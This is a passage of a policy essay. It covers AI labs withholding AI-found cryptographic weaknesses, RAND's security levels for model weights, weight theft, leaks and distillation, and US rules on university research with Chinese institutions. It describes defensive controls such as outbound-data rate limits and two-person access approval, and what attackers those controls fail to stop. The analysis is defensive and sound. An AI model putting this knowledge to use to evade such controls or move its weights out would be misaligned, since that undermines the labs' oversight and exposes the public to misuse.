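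In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent. His university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order within months. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had warned an engineers' association that publishing cryptography papers might violate export rules. Academics had only recently begun to do serious work on codes, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, feared that their papers would teach foreign governments to protect their messages better.

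Inman looked for an arrangement that both sides could accept. The American Council on Education convened a study group in 1980, and in February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes. If the two disagreed, a five-member panel would advise them, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could publish regardless of the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would damage research without keeping the knowledge from anyone. Some researchers submitted their papers and others never did. The practice faded as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad.

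IBM kept a codebreaking method secret for some sixteen years under a private arrangement with the NSA. Its researchers discovered the method, differential cryptanalysis, in the 1970s while designing the Data Encryption Standard. It works by tracking how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and an IBM researcher confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The secret lasted partly because few people outside governments were looking for such methods.

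### The discovery Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) notes that the agency cited discoveries by AI companies but named neither the companies nor the algorithms. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency said in a statement the same day that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread.

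Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't repair them and users have to switch to different algorithms. The American post-quantum standards aren't affected. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, have restricted access to the findings, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

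They had good reason to withhold the methods. Replacing an algorithm across banks, browsers and government systems takes years, and criminals would have a published attack immediately. Publication could also expose old messages, since the NSA believes that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Anthropic could publish the details of its attacks on two other algorithms in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because neither attack affected a system in use.

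Independent cryptographers can't check the claims while the methods are secret. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack like the July one on HAWK, a proposed signature standard, is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the discoverer's code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. On 30 November, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on a different branch of cryptography, and a panel of leading cryptographers quickly concluded that the main attack needed far more computation than older ones. For the withheld discovery, the public has to rely on officials. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate danger. His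 statement is good evidence that the discovery is real, but it doesn't help a hospital or a bank decide which of its systems to replace first.

The government influenced what Anthropic and OpenAI published, but apparently could not stop their cryptography research by asking. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, cites The New York Times as reporting that the NSA asked both companies to suspend this research. HeadTopics describes a narrower request, under which only tightly defined teams working closely with the agency would continue. The companies appear to be carrying on, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

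Like the 1981 scheme, this arrangement is voluntary and gives the NSA an early look. It should be easier to maintain, because the agency needs cooperation from two companies rather than a whole profession. Academics also build careers on publishing, whereas a lab gains little by releasing an attack on systems that its own customers use. But the 1981 scheme had a written procedure and a panel to advise on disagreements, and the two companies have described no equivalent. The agency's interests are also less clear now. In 1981 it worried mainly about losing access to foreign messages. In 2026 it wants American systems protected, but it has also learned of weaknesses in algorithms that much of the world still uses, and these could help it read foreign traffic. The companies have not disclosed whether they gave officials the full methods.

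Secrecy may not last long enough to protect everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. According to TagTeam's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, a June 2026 executive order gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to change how they exchange encryption keys and the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. IBM kept its method secret for longer than that, but two labs have now separately found weaknesses within months, using the kind of tool their competitors are also building.

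### RAND's five security levels

The companies can withhold a discovery only if nobody steals it or the model that made it. RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used yardstick for security against such theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
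|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| **SL2** | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| **SL3** | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| **SL4** | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| **SL5** | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

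The lower levels need ordinary good practice, such as strong passwords, prompt updates and staff training. At SL3 a lab must assume that an insider may help a thief, so it cuts down the number of people and machines that can reach the weights. SL4 and SL5 require much more isolation, specially secured hardware and strict physical protection, because a state can bribe staff, tamper with equipment before delivery or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would take several years and help from national security agencies.

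A simple defence against the theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds them. At one byte each, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes. Copying them at one megabyte a second would take nearly eight days, and the unusual traffic may raise an alarm long before then. The limit does not stop an employee who can carry out a disk, so labs combine it with other rules, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights.

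### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to security assessments that two people described to the Financial Times in December 2026. Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). OpenAI responded that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026).

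Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, reports that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers. Its report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights and hardware security keys. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without showing which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

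Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. Every new data centre adds places to attack, and attackers gain from better AI faster than defenders do. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company makes it harder for competitors to copy its models through ordinary accounts.

Security strong enough to stop a state would change how researchers work. Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes building a prototype of the company's main research systems under extreme security, cut off from outside networks, to measure how much productivity would be lost. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, and wants to finish most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027.

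In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security around its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. The last figure is hard to interpret, since so many fixes can mean either a thorough search or a weak starting point. The delay is a clearer sign of commitment, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

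### Thefts, leaks and distillation

No lab has publicly confirmed that a foreign state took the weights of a frontier model, though a skilled thief might leave no trace. Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the files online.

Ideas and designs have proved easier to take. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual. The break-in became public only in 2024. The best-documented theft was at Google. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer, with copying more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was working with Chinese start-ups. He moved the text through a notes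 application to avoid detection, and a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Outsiders can also use a model without stealing it, so expensive protection of the weights does little good if a supplier's staff can get access. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Only the contractors' employers had vetted them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, and that nobody reached weights or customer data.

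Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, happens on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. In its August risk report, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack, provided that the copy improves on high-risk tasks such as hacking. By volume, even the smallest campaign was more than fifteen times that size. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the period up to August, adds that one illicit distillation case involved the company's strongest class of models.

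Distillation gives a competitor less than stolen weights would. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei as saying that distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Theft law fits distillation poorly, because the developer willingly sends the answers to the customer. Developers usually respond by closing accounts and obscuring the output. Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase some of the working notes that Claude shows between steps, which noticeably reduced what models trained on its output learned about coding and hacking. However, the company rates its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. The Trump administration has considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight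 AI ban* (2026).

### Whether the state should protect the labs

The argument for public help is that no company can defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. It also recommends that the government share classified intelligence with labs, pay for protection that no company could justify commercially, and help vet staff. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a security firm that would gain business from several of the recommendations. RAND disclosed this conflict and asked independent reviewers to consider it.

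The economic argument for government help is that a lab suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If somebody stole Mythos and removed its safeguards, hospitals and power companies would suffer the attacks, and a rival state would gain the military benefit. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. That is a sound reason for the government to act, but not necessarily for taxpayers to pay. Chemical plants also endanger their neighbours, and governments make the owners pay for safety equipment. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, takes this view of the labs and told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Companies that raise tens of billions of dollars can afford guards and isolated networks, but the case for government help is strongest where they can't act themselves, in gathering secret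 intelligence about foreign hackers and threatening other states with retaliation.

Government help would probably require security clearances, which the United States normally gives only to its citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, found in a 2022 sample that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. Ding's case shows that the danger from insiders is real, but a rule that kept every foreigner away from the weights would exclude many of the people who build the models, and some might take their skills to a competitor abroad. Labs would lose much less talent by vetting each person with access to the most sensitive systems, whatever their nationality.

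Clearances would also give officials power over people inside the company. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of colleagues at SentinelOne, the security firm where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned within days. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have rarely examined the reasons for revoking a clearance. If Anthropic's researchers had needed clearances in February 2026, the government could have stopped their work by revoking them, without using the supply-chain statutes it has spent most of the year litigating.

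Classification would also weaken outside scrutiny. Anthropic gives its unredacted safety roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board and the trust that elects most of the board. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for independent evaluators to work inside the labs with employee-like access. If the same material were classified, the government would decide which evaluators could see it and whether they could publish what they found.

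*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a bargain in which a lab tells the government more about the models it uses internally in return for better security and access to energy. This could keep officials better informed but leave everyone else with less information than before.

A government could avoid many of these drawbacks by briefing a small cleared security team at each lab and testing the lab's defences, while leaving the research staff uncleared. OpenAI already has cleared employees for its Pentagon work, and Anthropic has held a facility clearance, so both have some experience with clearances. This approach would help a lab move towards SL4 but would be much less adequate at SL5, where the people most worth watching are the researchers who use the weights every day.

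## Universities: open science under security rules

Universities find it harder to keep secrets than frontier labs, which can limit access to their weights to a small vetted team. Universities admit students from all over the world, train them by having them do research, and promote staff largely for what they publish.

### What universities supply

Labs get most of their researchers from universities. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Universities also do much of the early research that companies later develop. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom, on two graphics cards made for video games.

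The Pentagon pays for basic research on many campuses, and a few universities run defence laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Universities also connect American science with other countries through foreign students, visiting scholars and joint papers, and these links cause most of the friction with security officials. Officials have leverage because the federal government pays for more than half of American university research.

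### The fundamental research exclusion

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, sponsored a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities. The panel found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss.

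The panel recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning that the United States should stay ahead by inventing faster than its rivals, which requires open communication. Its favourite example was the transistor. American companies freely shared what they knew about it in the early 1950s, and the country went on to dominate electronics.

The panel did not want everything open. It would allow restrictions on university research, but only for a technology that met four criteria at once:

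- It is developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or it is dual use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could supply it protects it equally well.

Research on monoclonal antibodies did not meet the panel's four criteria for restriction because it had no significant military use, and aerodynamic design did not meet them because the field was mature. Parts of microelectronics might. The panel worried most about know-how, the practical skill that people pick up by working in a laboratory for months and can rarely get from a paper. Where research met all four criteria but did not need to be classified, the panel would accept two restrictions. A funding agency could bar nationals of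 named countries from working directly on a project, and it could take 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript but could not require them.

President Reagan turned much of this advice into policy in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify it. Otherwise the government may not restrict it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.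 The exception for statutes has since become very important, because Congress has used laws to restrict unclassified research.

The export regulations apply the same idea to dual-use technology. Under section 734.8, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, technology that arises from fundamental research is outside export control if the researchers intend to publish it. A professor can therefore discuss it with a foreign student without making a deemed export. The researchers lose the exclusion in several ways:

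- They give a sponsor the right to block publication. A sponsor may delay a paper briefly to protect a patent, or check that it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, but it may not go further.
- They accept specific national security controls from the government, such as a rule that officials must approve publication or a bar on foreign participants.
- They decide to keep the results to themselves.

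Results that have lost the exclusion regain it once every restriction has ended and the researchers are free to publish. Losing the exclusion brings the technology back under the export rules, which may or may not require a licence, but doesn't in itself make the work illegal.

Under the regulation, the exclusion covers the results of research. Controlled technology given to researchers for their work stays controlled, however open the work is. Stanford University's staff guide, *Fundamental Research* (2021), says NSDD-189 was meant to go further and free the conduct of research from deemed export rules as well as its results.

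### One doctoral student, four projects

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a student visa is doing a doctorate in machine learning at an American university.

In her first project, she finds a way to train models with less computation and publishes the method, which the exclusion covers. She can also send her draft to a journal abroad without a licence unless a sponsor has restricted publication, according to an official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). If a chip company had paid for the work and could veto the paper, the exclusion would not apply. If the Pentagon had funded the work and her co-author worked at Fudan University in Shanghai, the grant could break a funding rule even though the method was completely open.

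Next she fine-tunes an open-weight model, which means training it further on her own examples. She needs no permission to download the original weights because they are already published, and she can publish her adapted version too. If she kept the new weights for a start-up, they would no longer be published research, but this would have few legal consequences. Even the licence requirement that Commerce stopped enforcing in 2025 covered only models trained on a scale no student could afford.

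Her nationality first matters in the third project, which tests a frontier lab's unreleased model. If the lab gives her the weights, it is probably making a deemed export to China, and Commerce could require a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic. If she only sends prompts and reads the answers, the lab has a good argument that it has released nothing. The contract may let the lab check her paper for confidential details, but if it also lets the lab suppress embarrassing findings, the project stops being fundamental research. A cautious lab might ask the university to leave Chinese students out, and a university that agreed would be accepting the kind of restriction that the exclusion is meant to rule out.

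In June 2026 she is running experiments on Anthropic's Fable over the internet when the Commerce Department's order arrives. She loses access to the model that evening, along with everyone else. If Anthropic could check nationality, her American colleagues could finish the experiments but she could not. Excluding her would not help, since Fable is her instrument, not her result. She could switch to an older Claude model or another company's, but she cannot complete measurements of one model on a different one.

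The exclusion protected the first two projects well and the last two badly. It rested on the assumption that a university would own or buy its equipment and that the valuable part would be the knowledge its research produced. But AI researchers increasingly depend on models that belong to companies.

### The computing gap

In 2012, researchers achieved an important result with two gaming graphics cards. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that by 2021 the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 index, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. In a 2024 paper on training models with university resources, Khandelwal and colleagues reported that most of the academic researchers they surveyed had no budget for renting cloud computing.

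Academics who want to study a frontier model can pay for hosted access, ask a lab for free credits, or work with it under contract. In each case the lab sets the terms and can retire the model. Open-weight models allow more thorough experiments, though the strongest ones are Chinese. Since January 2024 the NSF has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time and access to models. AI and chip companies donate some of these resources, so the programme reduces academics' dependence on any one company more than their dependence on the industry.

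The labs don't control what academics study, and plenty of good research needs little computing. But anyone who tests the most capable systems, including the outside critics whose work is most useful to the public, needs a company's cooperation. Government pressure on a lab can now interrupt university research without any official contacting a university.

### Chinese universities with military ties

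Some Chinese universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology, belong to the military. Seven others, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, developed while serving the arms industry. They are Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, the Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. China's defence industry agency helps to run many more universities, and ordinary universities may also contain a designated defence laboratory. These categories overlap under military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian firms, universities and technology serve military needs and military resources serve civilian ones.

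Under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, the Pentagon lists the institutions it considers dangerous. The July 2026 version of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* covers 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. The others are mostly Russian and Iranian. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities. China's commerce ministry responded that Washington was stretching the idea of national security and politicising scientific cooperation, according to *China condemns US move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (Arain, 2026).

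The Pentagon's list is a poor guide to Chinese strength in AI. It omits Peking University and Zhejiang University. Tsinghua University, where Zhipu originated, is represented only by a centre for security and strategy, and Huazhong University of Science and Technology only by one defence laboratory. The list also gives no reason for any entry, so an American professor cannot tell whether the concern about Fudan applies to the whole university or to a few departments.

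### Research-security law and disclosure

The American government first asked researchers to reveal their foreign ties and has since moved towards forbidding some of them. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a legal briefing, traces the change to NSPM-33, a memorandum that President Trump issued in the last week of his first term. President Biden's officials kept it and told agencies to collect more information from universities. The NSF now places restrictions on awards to people in "malign" foreign recruitment programmes, a legal term for schemes such as China's Thousand Talents Plan. It also requires training in research security.

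Universities must also report large foreign gifts and contracts under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act. The Education Department opened a new reporting portal at the start of 2026 and brought in the State Department to help run it and assess compliance. In August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle allegations that it had not disclosed employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and NSF projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026).

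Congress went beyond disclosure in the defence acts for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not award a university money "for the specific purposes of" fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution or anyone it employs. An assistant secretary can waive the ban case by case. The Pentagon's summary is broader than the statute. It covers any fundamental research that "involves" such collaboration, and also the use of a listed institution's equipment. It is unclear whether a model downloaded from Fudan would count as equipment.

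The funding ban in the defence acts withdraws money by statute, without classifying research or stopping anyone from publishing. It is therefore compatible with the wording of NSDD-189, but it gives up much of the directive's purpose. The 1985 directive based restrictions on whether the research was sensitive, whereas the defence acts base them on who the collaborator works for.

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit their foreign collaborations within two weeks and end the problematic ones. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In October the Pentagon reported that all 30 had complied, with more than 80 "termination-related actions". According to the release, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026),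 some of these were precautionary and involved partners who were not on the list. *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described them more definitely, as more than 80 terminated collaborations.

Eighty actions across 30 large universities is a small number, but in the precautionary ones, universities gave up relationships that no law forbade because an official had written to them. The Pentagon did not have to withdraw a grant from any of them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, lost its business and continued to grow. A big research university that lost its federal money would have to close laboratories, so such universities are closer to being instruments of the state than the leading AI labs are, at least in their choice of research partners.

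The NSF plans to follow the Pentagon. In July 2026 it published *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. According to Ohio State University's summary, senior researchers on NSF projects will not be able to collaborate with, hold posts at or take money from organisations on any of 12 government lists while the award lasts. The NSF intends to apply this in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* relays a report that the lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions.

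A separate White House plan to rewrite the rules for all federal grants has stalled. A spending law passed in September stops the Office of Management and Budget from finalising it before 11 December, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that the NSF has dropped its plan to adopt the proposed rules early. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in May, would extend collaboration bans to other federally funded research.

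### Visas

In May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion, and President Biden left the proclamation in place. The rule exempted undergraduates. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that it would keep out between 3,000 and 5,000 graduate students a year. The government did not publish the list of organisations, so applicants could not know in advance whether a university they had attended would disqualify them.

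In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the House committee was among the critics who called that number a security threat. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, which made recruiting postdoctoral researchers from abroad much more expensive.

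Corson's panel thought that casual contact with research hardly mattered, and that the real risk was a suspect visitor's long involvement in a sensitive project. Admitting or excluding students by the hundred thousand is poorly matched to that risk. A vetting system built on the panel's advice would look closely at a few hundred laboratory placements.

### What congressional investigators found

The strongest evidence of risk comes from two reports by the House Select Committee on the CCP. *Fox in the Henhouse* (September 2025) identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. More than 700 of them involved institutions tied to China's defence industry, including the Seven Sons universities. *Containment Breach* found about 4,350 papers that acknowledged Energy Department support and had Chinese collaborators, roughly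 2,200 of them with defence-linked partners.

These totals measure contact rather than harm. A paper on weather models counts the same as one on missile materials, and the public can read both. The committee's case studies are more useful. In one, Americans took part in hypersonics research with one of the Seven Sons, a university that develops such weapons for the Chinese military. In another, joint work on nitrogen with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences allegedly helped China develop more powerful explosives. A document that the committee attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering credits one American professor's 12-year partnership with narrowing China's technology gap. Institutions often exaggerate the results of their own programmes, but this is still better evidence than Corson's panel had of any Soviet gain from open science.

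The report also describes Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student at Duke University who worked on an Air Force-funded "invisibility cloak" that bent microwaves around an object. With his professors' approval, he brought a Chinese laboratory into the work. He allegedly passed the laboratory unpublished research, and China later mass-produced similar materials, reportedly for stealth aircraft. This is a clear case of the know-how problem, and the export exclusion made no difference because Liu did not need to read a published paper. Better supervision of the partnership or a ban on the partner might have stopped him.

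The Pentagon has accepted much of the committee's argument. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026) describes a December 2025 memo from Emil Michael that bars fundamental research funding for listed Chinese military companies, sets up a shared database of risk reviews, and orders damage assessments of selected cases. If the Pentagon published those assessments, they would show much more than a count of papers can.

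### Talent and the cost of restriction

A 2025 study by Johnston and Zegart for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had ever had an American affiliation, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States. It also found that DeepSeek's core team of 31 was experienced and well cited, contrary to stories that the company was staffed by unknown young graduates.

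The Hoover Institution (2026) repeated the exercise in June with 356 authors and seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked in more than one country, 70% ended up in China, and people with longer stays in the United States were no more likely to remain there. The 80 authors with American experience were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations.

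The finding that most of the Chinese company's staff trained at home is robust, and it limits what visa rules can do, since those rules don't affect researchers who never apply to come to the United States. The finding about people who return is weaker, because a study of a Chinese company's staff will naturally include many people who live in China and miss everyone who trained in America and stayed. Federal surveys of doctoral graduates show that about four in five Chinese nationals with American science and engineering doctorates were still in the country five years later. Most Chinese students therefore add to American research for years, including at the frontier labs, while a smaller but very capable group takes its training home.

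Several studies have measured the harm caused by earlier restrictions. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted researchers over undisclosed Chinese ties and lost or dropped many of its academic cases.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (2024) | American life scientists who had worked with China and those who had worked with other countries | The first group's productivity fell, relative to the second, after federal investigations began |
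| Aghion and colleagues (2023) | Chinese researchers with and without earlier American co-authors | The quality of work by those who had relied on Americans declined |
| Xie and colleagues (2023) | Survey answers from about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States | 61% had thought of leaving, and 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying again |

The survey recorded intentions, and frightened people may have been more willing to answer it. The first two studies are more convincing because each has a comparison group, and together they show that separation hurt both countries. A supporter of restriction could reasonably see China's loss as the goal, but the losses fell across science generally, and none of these studies measures the effect on AI separately.

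Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index found that the number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but grew only 2% in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. The pandemic stopped most travel around that time, so the slowdown can't be attributed to security policy alone.

### High walls or wide ones

Policymakers later summed up the approach of Corson's panel as "high walls around narrow areas". Supporters argue that officials can't stop a rival from reading most university research, that a few fields hold nearly all the dangerous know-how, and that officials guard research poorly when they have to guard all of it. Openness also attracts the foreign students on whom American laboratories rely. *Security versus Openness*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, defends the simplest version, in which the government decides before a project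 begins whether to classify it or leave it alone.

In 2024 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reached a similar view in a study for the NSF. *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the group opposed broad controls on sensitive fields and preferred to manage risks project by project. Two years later the NSF chose lists of forbidden partners instead.

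The case for wider restriction starts with the House Select Committee on the CCP's argument that Chinese universities answer to the state, so even a trustworthy Chinese colleague of an American professor may have to pass on whatever the army wants. Exchange is also one-sided, since China has cut foreign access to its largest database of academic papers. The committee adds in *From Ph.D. to PLA*, its report on Chinese students in Pentagon projects, that calling research fundamental "does not make it harmless". Lists are also easier to administer than judgments about each project, which most universities have no intelligence officers to make.

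The panel's own reasoning also supports this side. The panel accepted the risks of openness because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secretive, and Soviet industry was slow to use new science. "Security by accomplishment" worked against an opponent that could read American papers but do little with them. Those conditions don't hold in China, where DeepSeek turned published research into competitive models within about two years of its founding.

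China's growing abilities also weaken the case for restriction, because the United States is no longer the only source of most AI research. The panel's four criteria lead to quite different conclusions for campuses and labs.

| Criterion | A training method from a university | A frontier lab's unpublished training methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast-moving, with quick application** | Yes | Yes |
| **Military or dual use, with production techniques** | Yes | Yes |
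| **Significant military benefit to a rival soon** | Usually small | Probably |
| **No other source** | No, since Chinese labs publish comparable work | Often, for some months |

By this test, security restrictions should apply mainly to the labs and to the few university projects that handle a lab's unreleased models. A ban organised by institution restricts different work. Ocean University of China is on the Section 1286 list, so a joint study of plankton with it would be ineligible for Pentagon money. A joint paper with Peking University on training more capable models would not break the same rule. Adding Peking University to the list would close that gap, but would also end collaboration in every field where the panel saw no danger.

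A better rule would consider both the partner and the subject. It would forbid Pentagon-funded work in any field with the Seven Sons and the Chinese army's universities, because the House committee's cases show the risks of such partnerships. It would forbid projects with civilian universities such as Fudan only if they meet the four criteria. Officials would have to name the sensitive subjects publicly and keep the list short, as Corson's panel also asked. In 1982 the government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages.

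## China's military-civil fusion and its private labs

The United States limits research with Chinese universities on the assumption that a civilian institution in China may also be working for the army. This assumption comes from military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy under which the civilian economy and the army are meant to serve each other. American officials apply the same reasoning to companies, and have blacklisted several firms behind China's best AI models. A lab can act for the state without selling to the army, so such sales are only part of the evidence about its role.

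### The policy and its results

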